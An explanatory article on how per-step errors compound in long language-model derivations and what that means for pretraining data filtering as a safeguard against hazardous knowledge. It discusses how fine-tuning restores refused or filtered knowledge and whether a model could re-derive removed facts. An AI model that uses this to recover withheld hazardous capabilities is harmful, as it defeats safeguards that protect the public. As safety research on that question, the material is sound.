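# Error compounding in long chains of scientific derivation by language models

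## Filtered training data and the argument from long derivations

Error compounding is the build-up of mistakes in a chain of reasoning where each inference relies on earlier ones. Language models now work on scientific problems by writing out long sequences of inferences, and one early mistake can invalidate everything after it. Error compounding also matters in a debate about safety. Some developers remove hazardous facts from training data so that a model never learns them, but a model that keeps its general science might derive them again. One argument is that such a derivation fails whenever it is long, because even a small chance of error at each inference leaves very little chance of getting all of them right.

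### Storage and reasoning in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network goes through them in order, assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numerical weights, to make the actual next token more probable. This first and longest phase of training is called pretraining. Nobody enters facts by hand, but after enough sentences about ice, the network gives "0" a high probability after "in Celsius, water freezes at". Saying that the model has stored this fact means little more than that it makes this prediction. Shorter rounds of training, together called post-training, then make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests.

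A model can also reach an answer it has not stored by writing intermediate results first. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so in this written working, called a chain of thought, a line of algebra can serve as a premise for the line below it. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The answer usually depends on this chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports results for five open models on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems. Depending on the model, the chain was necessary for 84 to 92 percent of the problems on which the model finished it. On another set, MATH-500, the range was 72 to 83 percent.

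### Taking material out of the training text

Training a model to refuse to state a fact leaves the fact in its weights. This is a poor safeguard for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can recover the fact by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on text the user chooses). With pretraining data filtering, developers instead run an automatic test over the training text, remove whatever it flags, and train a model from scratch on the rest.

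In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They aimed to remove biology that specialists had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. One filter sent any training document with two or more of these terms to a small classifier, which judged the whole text. About 92 percent of documents had fewer than two terms, so the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The other, stricter filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Each model, whether or not its data was filtered, trained on 550 billion tokens.

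The standard test for this material is a poor measure of what a model doesn't know, because always picking the longest of the four answer options scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models scored at chance, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, using 10,000 weight updates, and they still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred updates.

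Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because it removes a third of the margin over guessing. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the experiment had little room to show a large effect.

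Filtering whole documents is coarse, because an otherwise harmless article may contain one revealing sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered single tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked each medical token. In one variant, the model still read the marked tokens but got no training signal for predicting them; in the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the placeholder variant's predictions on medical text with less than 1/7000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions and did slightly worse in biology than unfiltered models.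 The effect of filtering grew with model size across the range they trained, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Neither result means that a filter catches everything. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish text slipped past the filter, the models quickly became less ignorant of Spanish. They also point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* reaches 98 percent recall only at 44 percent precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

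How long a filtered model's ignorance lasts under fine-tuning depends heavily on how it is measured. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needs before it predicts such articles as well as an unfiltered one. Models of about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. Periodic updates during pretraining that pushed the model away from the removed documents raised the figure to 2.09 million. All three figures are far below the 305 million tokens that failed to restore the biology scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Different models and filters account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from what each team measured, since a model relearns general medical prose more easily than the particular facts an expert would ask about.

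The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It lists cost, filtering errors and damage to the dataset among the drawbacks. Filtering in practice can be much cruder than in the experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

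### When the missing fact follows from what remains

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a test in which the filter did not help. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a layperson could answer easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it.

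A model has almost nothing to work out when the prompt contains the answer. If the prompt and the training data contain only general principles, the model must derive the missing fact through a long argument. A weak model will fail, but a strong reasoning model might not need the fact in its training data, just as the first person to discover it didn't. A commenter on O'Brien's work raised this objection early on, in a discussion collected in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026). The commenter argued that a model would reconstruct a filtered fact using the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer cannot remove those abilities and keep the model useful. The same commenter acknowledged that language models had so far been bad at this sort of invention. O'Brien has since become more doubtful of filtering as a sole defence for open-weight models. He expects that aggressive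 filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities improve, and he stresses fine-tuning and material supplied in the prompt.

The filtering experiments provide little evidence about derivation, because they measured what a model has stored and none of them tested a reasoning model. Rathi and Radford think a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Even then, they expect it would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give automatic monitors more text to inspect.

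Chess experiments provide some evidence on what general skill can replace. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, against 68 to 71 percent for models with full training. The rule that a player must get out of check carried over much less well. A model that had read replies to check, but had never been trained to predict them, put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that a model needs less of the withheld data to catch up as it improves. Their chess models write no intermediate working, so the result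 concerns generalisation during training, not whether a model can reach a missing fact by explicit inference. Discussing that second question requires a way of counting inferences.

### Steps, chains and the pendulum

A derivation chain is a sequence of inferences from known premises to a conclusion, in which later inferences use earlier results. A step is one inference in the chain, at a stated level of detail. One example is the derivation of a pendulum's period. A bob of mass m hangs on a light string of length L and swings through a small angle θ from the vertical. The premises are Newton's second law and the bob's weight, mg.

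1. The part of the weight that acts along the bob's path is −mg sin θ.
2. The acceleration along the path is Lθ″, where θ″ is the second derivative of the angle with respect to time.
3. By Newton's second law, mLθ″ = −mg sin θ, so θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.
4. For small swings sin θ is close to θ, so θ″ = −(g/L)θ.
5. The solutions of this equation are cosine waves with angular frequency ω = √(g/L).
6. A wave of angular frequency ω repeats after a time 2π/ω, so the period is T = 2π√(L/g).

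The chain length, n, is the number of steps that must all be right for the conclusion to be right. Here n is 6. Lines that the conclusion does not depend on do not count, so a student who also works out the height of the swing and gets it wrong still has the right period. Steps also differ from tokens, since writing out line 5 could take ten tokens or several hundred.

But the count of 6 depends on how much detail we choose to write out. A physicist would give the derivation in two steps, first that the bob is a harmonic oscillator with ω² = g/L and then that its period follows. A careful textbook would use more steps. Line 5 alone would split into guessing a cosine, differentiating it, differentiating again, substituting, cancelling the common factor and taking a square root. Expanding every line this way gives about twenty steps. A computer proof checker that had to start from the axioms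 of the real numbers would need far more. The physics and the conclusion are the same in every version.

The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that a step is wrong, given that all earlier steps are right. It also depends on the derivation's level of detail, because a coarse step includes the risk of error in every smaller step it contains. An error rate measured on single lines of algebra therefore cannot be combined with a step count taken from a textbook outline, and a claim such as "fifty steps are too many" is meaningless unless the size of the steps is specified.

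*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a method that collects five solutions to the same problem from one model and keeps a step only if the inference it builds on appears in two or three of them. On a set of formal-logic problems, the main filter removed 35 percent of the steps written by a Gemini model and 53 percent of those written by GPT-5.4-nano. The paper attributes the difference to the nano solutions agreeing less often on how to divide up the same proof.

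### The argument and what would refute it

With these terms the argument from long derivations runs as follows.

1. The filtered model has not stored the fact, so it must derive it.
2. The derivation needs n steps.
3. Each step has some chance ε of being wrong.
4. That chance is constant along the chain and independent from step to step.
5. The model does not repair its errors.

The chance of a correct derivation is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n, so past some length the model cannot in practice derive the fact.

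Premise 1 fails if the fact gets into the model some other way. The filter may have missed a document, or a user may paste the fact into the prompt. The model may also infer the fact from scattered hints during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities could state, with no chain of thought, that the unnamed city was Paris. The paper also found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complex structures.

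A critic could refute premise 2 by showing a shorter chain than the one its defender had in mind. The pendulum's period can also be derived from conservation of energy, by a somewhat different route. The chain also starts from whatever the model has retained after filtering. If the model has retained the standard result about harmonic oscillators, it can stop deriving at line 4 and recall the rest. The relevant n is the number of steps from the nearest retained fact, which may be small if the filter is narrow.

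Premise 3 is hard to refute because almost nothing has an error rate of exactly zero, though using a reliable computer program for the algebra comes close for some steps. The premise would be harmless if ε were so small that it hardly mattered at the derivation lengths in question.

Premise 4 can be tested by measurement. It is false if a model's chance of failing at the fiftieth step, after forty-nine correct ones, differs from its chance of failing at the fifth. It is also false if errors cluster, for instance because a few steps are hard and the others nearly certain. Premise 5 is false if a model corrects an error, whether it finds the error itself or something external, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test, catches it.

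The argument also makes two assumptions that are not in the list. One is that only a single attempt counts. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is useless to someone who gets one try and cannot check the result, but quite useful to someone who can run it a thousand times and recognise a right answer. Evidence that users or models can tell good derivations from bad ones would undercut this assumption and make the argument much weaker.

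The argument also assumes that the route is known, which is too generous to the model. The six lines above give each step in order, but someone starting from Newton's laws and a blank page must think of splitting the weight along the path and of replacing sin θ with θ. One could test this by giving a model the same problem with and without the list of steps. If it carries out every line correctly with the steps but fails without them, then ε and n do not capture what makes the fact hard to derive.

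## How per-step error rates multiply along a chain

Suppose that a model already has the list of steps and only has to carry them out. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − ε. Since ε is the chance of error when everything earlier is right, the model then gets the second step right in a fraction 1 − ε of the runs that survived the first, and both steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)². Continuing in this way, the chance that all n steps are right is

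(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This formula assumes that ε is constant and that the model repairs none of its errors. It does not require the steps to be independent, as people often assume, if ε is the error rate given that all earlier steps were correct. Probabilities conditional on earlier success can always be multiplied, even if the steps influence one another. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that take several linked lookups, such as the birth date of the lead actor in a film by a certain director, and allows each lookup its own success rate.

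To find the horizon, set (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to the chosen success level s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression and rounds the result up to a whole number of steps. When the per-step error rate ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the horizon for 50 percent success is about 0.69/ε steps.

| Per-step error rate ε | Steps until success falls to 90% | Steps until it falls to 50% | Steps until it falls to 1% |
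|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 11 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 4,603 |

The 90 percent column suits a user with a single attempt, who is limited to about ten steps at an error rate of 1 percent. A user who can try hundreds of times and check the results can use the 1 percent column, where chains can be more than forty times as long.

For small ε, the success probability is also close to e^(−nε), where nε is roughly the expected number of errors in the whole chain. This partly settles the problem of how finely to divide a derivation, because splitting every step into ten smaller ones, each with a tenth of the error rate, leaves nε and the prediction unchanged.

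Published step accuracies do not always match this definition of ε. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updated its previous result correctly, even when that result was already wrong. Their reported accuracy therefore combines steps taken before any error with steps taken after one, and accuracy will differ between these groups if a model errs more often after its own mistakes.

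### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

At an error rate of 1 percent per step, which would be an excellent score on most tests, a chain of 500 steps succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts. The argument from long derivations relies on this calculation. But halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a chain can have with the same chance of success. Halving it three times, to 0.125 percent, raises the 500-step chain's chance of success to about 53 percent.

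Sinha and colleagues emphasise that each doubling of the 50 percent horizon takes a smaller improvement in step accuracy than the one before. For the horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50 percent to about 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 percent. A test made of single steps would therefore show progress slowing while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. They use this to reconcile slowing gains on short tests with a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the horizon on software tasks had been doubling every seven months.

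The same arithmetic can sound discouraging. In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Razied describes halving the error rate as an outstanding feat that "merely doubles" the length of a coherent text. Razied and Sinha's team agree about the formula but differ over how hard it is to halve ε, which is an empirical question about training and model size.

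### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known use of the formula in an argument against autoregressive models, the standard kind, which write one token after another. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

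His slide shows the correct answers as a small tree inside the much larger tree of all possible token sequences. In this picture, a sequence that leaves the small tree can never return. If an answer that states a wrong value and later corrects it still counts as correct, then the sequence never left the small tree, and e is lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of the argument to a 2022 position paper by LeCun and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error probability is constant, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that in his slides for a September 2025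 seminar he added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the formula but kept the same conclusion.

According to Razied, a model fails to recover from errors because it is trained on text written by people but generates text from its own output, which is slightly different. In a chess commentary, for example, it may write that a queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books seldom contain that mistake, so the training data has few examples of how to continue after it, and the model goes on as if the queen were gone. Programs that learn by copying an expert have the same difficulty, because the expert's record rarely includes blunders to recover from. The writer Gwern replied in the same discussion that a model that writes out its reasoning can put down a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

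LeCun's argument also covers fewer systems than its slogan suggests. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he discusses systems in which a language model produces many candidate sequences and a second network picks the best, and he says that these are "no longer pure LLMs". His objection therefore applies to a model writing one answer straight through, and someone trying to re-derive a filtered fact doesn't have to work that way.

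### Counting tokens and counting inferences

The exponent in LeCun's argument is the number of tokens, while in the argument from long derivations it is the number of inferences. A model might write out the six-step derivation of the pendulum's period in 300 tokens. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, it would succeed 94 percent of the time. With 1 percent per token, it would make three fatal mistakes on average and succeed only 5 percent of the time.

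If every token has the same chance e of a fatal mistake, a step of k tokens has an error rate of 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ, or roughly ke. At fifty tokens per step, 1 percent per step corresponds to about 0.02 percent per token, and counting in steps or in tokens gives the same result for the whole chain. Combining the rate for one unit with the length in the other gives a wrong result. Miranda calculates that the chance of success halves after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent and after about 700 at 0.1 percent, but also lets the same exponent stand for words, proof steps or tactics (single commands in a computer-checked proof). Seventy proof steps can be a substantial piece of mathematics, far more than the two or three sentences that seventy tokens make up.

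Tokens do not in fact carry the same risk. Once a model has written the first half of a long word, the second half is nearly certain, and choosing "so" over "therefore" cannot invalidate a proof. A model may also restate a line in words, which adds tokens but no new inference that has to be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into the formula by separating k key tokens, with error rate e_key, from the remaining n − k, with a much lower rate e_non:

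P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

One paper cites a measurement that about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and treats those as the key tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if every token has a 1 percent error rate, the chance that the text has no errors is about 0.004 percent. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others carry none, the chance is about 40 percent.

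Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so the success rate falls more slowly than exponentially or even levels off. The 9 percent figure doesn't support this, because if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, their number grows in proportion to the length and the success rate still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. The team describes the model as a synthesis of other people's results and has not fitted it to data. Slower growth in key tokens seems plausible for an essay that commits to a few facts early and then elaborates on them, but much less plausible for a derivation, where every additional necessary step adds at least one new decision.

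### When a few steps carry most of the risk

Steps differ in difficulty as much as tokens do. If the i-th step has error rate εᵢ, given that everything before it is right, the chance that the whole chain is right is

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ).

Suppose a chain has 40 steps, of which 38 succeed 99.9 percent of the time and two succeed 60 percent of the time. The probability that all 38 easy steps succeed is 0.999³⁸, or about 96 percent. The probability that both hard steps succeed is 0.6², or 36 percent. The whole chain therefore succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and the two hard steps account for nearly all of the loss.

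The average step accuracy here is 97.9 percent, which predicts a 43 percent success rate over 40 steps. Using the average overestimates the chain's success rate whenever steps differ in accuracy. Using the worst step instead gives a valid lower bound, but it is too low to be useful. Wan and colleagues point out that if every step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the chain succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 40 percent and 40 steps, that bound is about one in a billion.

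The gap between 43 and 35 percent is modest, but the average error rate is much less accurate for predicting the effect of a change to the chain. Removing half of the easy steps barely changes the 35 percent chance of success, and making all 38 easy steps perfect raises it only to 36 percent. Raising the two hard steps from 60 to 90 percent raises it to 78 percent. If the derivation grows by 40 more easy steps, the true chance of success falls to 33 percent, but applying the original chain's average error rate to all 80 steps gives a prediction of 18 percent.

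Even the 50 percent horizon of such a chain cannot be interpreted without knowing where the two hard steps are, because their position changes the horizon but not the average step accuracy. If both come first, success drops to 36 percent after two steps, and the horizon is 2. If both come last, success stays above 96 percent for 38 steps, and the horizon is 40.

A large step count is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot derive a fact filtered from its training data. Hundreds of lines of routine algebra may add less protection than one inference that the model usually gets wrong. The protection may also vanish quickly, because a better model, or a person who supplies two hints, could remove most of the difficulty without shortening the derivation.

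### Derivations that branch and rejoin

Some derivations branch. A proof can establish several lemmas separately and combine them at the end, for example. In that case n is the number of distinct results the conclusion depends on, including the conclusion itself, rather than the length of the longest path from a premise to the conclusion.

Suppose a derivation proves ten lemmas in two steps each and combines them in one final step. The longest path has 3 steps, but all 21 steps have to be right. At an error rate of 5 percent per step, calculating the success rate from all 21 steps gives 34 percent, while using only the longest path gives 86 percent. If two branches use the same lemma and the model proves it only once, its steps should be counted once. Counting them in each branch would make the derivation look riskier than it is.

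Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the simplest case, putting two unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and counting a run as successful only if both answers are right. Neither problem needs the other's answer, so combining them doesn't lengthen the derivation of either. If success on one problem is independent of success on the other, the chance of getting both right is the product of the two success rates.

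*How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a physics task with many more branches, in which a model multiplies Pauli strings. A Pauli string is a row of symbols, each I, X, Y or Z, that stand for small matrices used in quantum mechanics. To multiply two strings, one multiplies the symbols at each position. Each product is a new symbol, sometimes with a factor such as i or −i, where i is the square root of −1. The product of all these factors is called the phase. For XYZ and YYX, the products are X·Y = iZ, Y·Y = I and Z·X = iY. The phase is i·i = −1, so the result is −ZIY.

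No local product depends on any other, but one wrong factor at any position is enough to spoil the phase. If one combines the factors in pairs, doubling the length of the strings adds a single step to the longest path, while the number of local products that must be right doubles. With a constant error rate the chance of success therefore falls exponentially with the length of the strings, however short the longest path stays. (The accuracies that Hou and colleagues measured fall even faster.)

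### Right answers from wrong steps

A wrong derivation can still end in the right answer. In the Pauli example, a model that wrote −i instead of i at both the first and third positions would still find the correct phase, because (−i)(−i) is also −1. Two sign errors in a page of algebra can cancel in the same way. A model may also recall the final result and write a faulty derivation that leads to it, or pick the right option on a multiple-choice test despite an error in its reasoning.

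Test designers can make such accidents rarer. In the main task of Sinha and colleagues, a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. They drew the numbers from a wide range, −99 to 99, so that a later error would rarely cancel an earlier one. Wan and colleagues count a step as successful only if its result is correct and follows from the previous result. Liu and colleagues warn that checking an extracted answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound, though they do not measure how often unsound reasoning leads to a correct answer.

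The effect on a measured accuracy is easy to work out. Let C be the chance that the whole chain is right, and let g be the chance that a broken chain still ends in the right answer. The share of right answers is then

A = C + (1 − C)g.

A chain of 40 steps with a 5 percent error rate per step is right 13 percent of the time. If the test has four options and a broken chain leads to a random guess (g = 25 percent), the answer is right 35 percent of the time. Treating that 35 percent as chain accuracy would give an ε of 2.6 percent, about half the true rate, and a horizon of 27 steps instead of 14. At 200 steps the chain is almost never right but the score is still 25 percent, which could look as if errors had stopped accumulating. Guessing can also do better than chance, as it did on the biology test where the longest option was often right.

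Some scoring errors make models look less accurate than they are. Sinha and colleagues counted a reply in the wrong format as a mistake even if the sum was right, and for most of their models roughly a tenth of replies had a faulty format. In tests with few possible answers, though, lucky hits are likely to be the larger problem.

A lucky answer is as useful as a derived one to someone who only wants the fact and can tell that it is right. But g, the chance of reaching the right answer by luck, depends on how many answers are possible. It is usually much smaller when a model has to produce a formula than when it chooses among four options, because there are far more ways to be wrong. An error rate inferred from multiple-choice scores will therefore make long open-ended derivations look easier than they are.

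## How accuracy falls as problems get deeper

To measure how errors accumulate, researchers give models problems in which every step is of the same kind and only the number of steps changes. Two studies from 2026 reached seemingly contradictory results. In one, most models were close to perfect on chains of 128 logical steps, while in the other, every model failed most of the time after five. The two teams defined a step very differently, and one used a test that a model could pass without following the chain.

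### Computation graphs and long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) described each problem as a computation graph. Each value in the working is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 into 343. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. The chain length n is the number of computed nodes, since all of them have to be right.

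"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55 percent. On the largest problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If GPT-4's errors had accumulated at a constant rate per product, it would have got about 23 percent of the five-digit problems right, so its accuracy fell faster than simple compounding predicts.

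Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on the full written working and when they trained it for much longer. They concluded that the models do not learn the procedure, but recognise pieces of computation that resemble pieces in their training data and string them together. The models often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong, which fits this explanation. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits.

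The fine-tuning results are good evidence about GPT-3, which failed even after being shown every line of the method. They are weaker evidence about transformers in general (the type of network behind most language models), because a larger model or different training might generalise where GPT-3 did not. *Faith and Fate* makes a second claim, that early errors spread and make accuracy fall exponentially, which doesn't depend on pattern matching. A model that had learned the procedure but made an error once in a hundred steps would show the same exponential fall.

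### What later models changed

Later models fail on much longer problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) notes that the logic benchmarks of 2021 to 2023 stopped at proofs about five steps deep, which were hard for the models of the time. The eight reasoning models it tests hardly ever fail at such depths.

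But accuracy still falls as problems get longer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made easy tasks longer without making them harder. In one task, a model had to count how often each word on a list occurred in a paragraph. With a six-word list and a paragraph of at least 150 words, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 95 percent of the problems within five tries, and DeepSeek's R1 solved 35 percent. When the paragraphs reached 2,000 words, o1 also fell below 40 percent. Malek and colleagues attribute such failures partly to accumulated errors, and partly to long contexts and to models guessing instead of computing.

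They also found traces of the pattern matching that Dziri and colleagues described. Leading models did well on a collection of famous puzzles but poorly on versions that a small edit had made trivial, often because they repeated the reasoning for the famous version. In one puzzle, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to a third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. This is impossible with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of the three colours, but trivial if two of the colours have 15 each, because those two groups can pair off. The models did better when the same trivial problem was about football fans instead of chameleons, so they were able to do the reasoning, but the memorised puzzle interfered with it.

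The best-known dispute over this decline concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Beyond a critical size, accuracy collapsed completely, and this could happen even when the prompt contained the full solution procedure. Critics objected that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the scoring may have ignored limits on how much a model can write. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves, so a model that has to list them all may run out of room before it makes a mistake. Malek and colleagues note that one of the critiques began as a joke, but they accept some of its points. They still see accuracy fall with length in their own tasks. The criticisms therefore weaken the claim of a sudden and total collapse much more than the claim that long problems are harder.

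### Arithmetic procedures from 5 to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested models on problems that supply every step. Each prompt contains two numbers and a list of instructions, such as adding the first result to the second and then dividing by an earlier one. The model only has to carry them out and report the last value. The team gave 55,000 of these problems to 15 models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, but did not test the leading commercial models. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on problems with 5 steps to 20 percent on those with 95.

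No single per-step error rate fits these two figures. An accuracy of 63 percent at 5 steps implies an ε of about 9 percent, which would give one success in 6,500 at 95 steps. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard arithmetic. If half of the runs had an error rate of 1 percent and the other half 20 percent, the average accuracy would be 64 percent at 5 steps and 19 percent at 95. These rates are invented to illustrate how an average over many models can flatten out even when every model follows the exponential formula exactly.

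Models also scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. In the multiplication problems, the numbers grow as the chain goes on, which makes late steps far harder than early ones. Some answers in the set have about 190 digits, and Panda and colleagues required a match to three decimal places. Some of the fall in accuracy that looks like compounding therefore comes from bigger numbers.

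Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step's inputs could come from. Average accuracy dropped by about 24 points when an instruction could use any of the last seven results instead of only the most recent, even though the number of steps and the operations stayed the same. The only difference was that the model had more earlier values to find and keep apart.

### Grids, variables and alliances

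Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide the sharpest contrast between kinds of step in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*. They designed three tasks and varied the number of steps from 5 to 50, giving each model 40 problems at each length. In the first task, a model rotates and shifts a 3 × 3 grid of symbols. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, each step adds one alliance or rivalry among ten agents, and the model must work out everything that follows for the others. For example, an ally's ally may also become an ally.

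The best of the five models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. The team could not get access to any reasoning models.

| Steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variables | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 98% | 35% |
| 10 | 25% | 90% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 55% | 5% |

On the alliance task, the five models failed 1,953 of 2,000 problems. The few successes are doubtful, because 56 percent of Claude's right answers on this task came after a wrong intermediate step, compared with 8 percent on the variables task.

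Chapra and colleagues fitted the formula from the previous section to each task and got per-step accuracies for Claude of 98.7 percent on the variables task, 92.9 percent on the grid task and 86.3 percent on the alliances task. The formula fits the variables task well, predicting 52 percent accuracy at 50 steps, where Claude scored 55 percent. The other two fits are looser than the paper suggests. On the grid task, the formula predicts 48 percent at 10 steps and 2.5 percent at 50, but Claude scored 25 and 10 percent. For the alliances task, the paper gives a 50 percent horizon of 4.7 steps and reports that this matches the data, but Claude scored only 35 percent on the shortest problems, which had 5 steps. That score alone implies a horizon of about 3.3 steps.

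*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) reports that accuracy on state tracking (keeping an exact record of something that changes at each step) falls to 50 percent at 19 to 31 steps. Yiu argues that the architecture causes this limit, partly because fine-tuning models on ideal solutions improved them by less than 3 points. But Claude's accuracy was 55 percent after 50 updates of seven variables, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of 19 to 31 steps. Whatever the architecture contributes, the number of steps models can track clearly varies widely with the task.

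### The study with 128 steps

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested models on chains of the simplest step, applying an if-then rule. Each prompt lists rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random strings in place of the letters, and states that A is true. The model must say whether the last item in the chain is true. On chains of 128 rules, 11 of the 16 open-weight models made no errors, three more scored 95 percent, and the worst scored 70 percent. Some of these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most tasks.

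These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could get 100 percent by ignoring the rules and always answering "True", which is the correct answer to every question in this part of the test. The seven models without reasoning training all got perfect scores with replies limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out 128 inferences. In another part of the test, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the middle of the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The same seven models scored zero or almost zero, usually because they answered "True" again.

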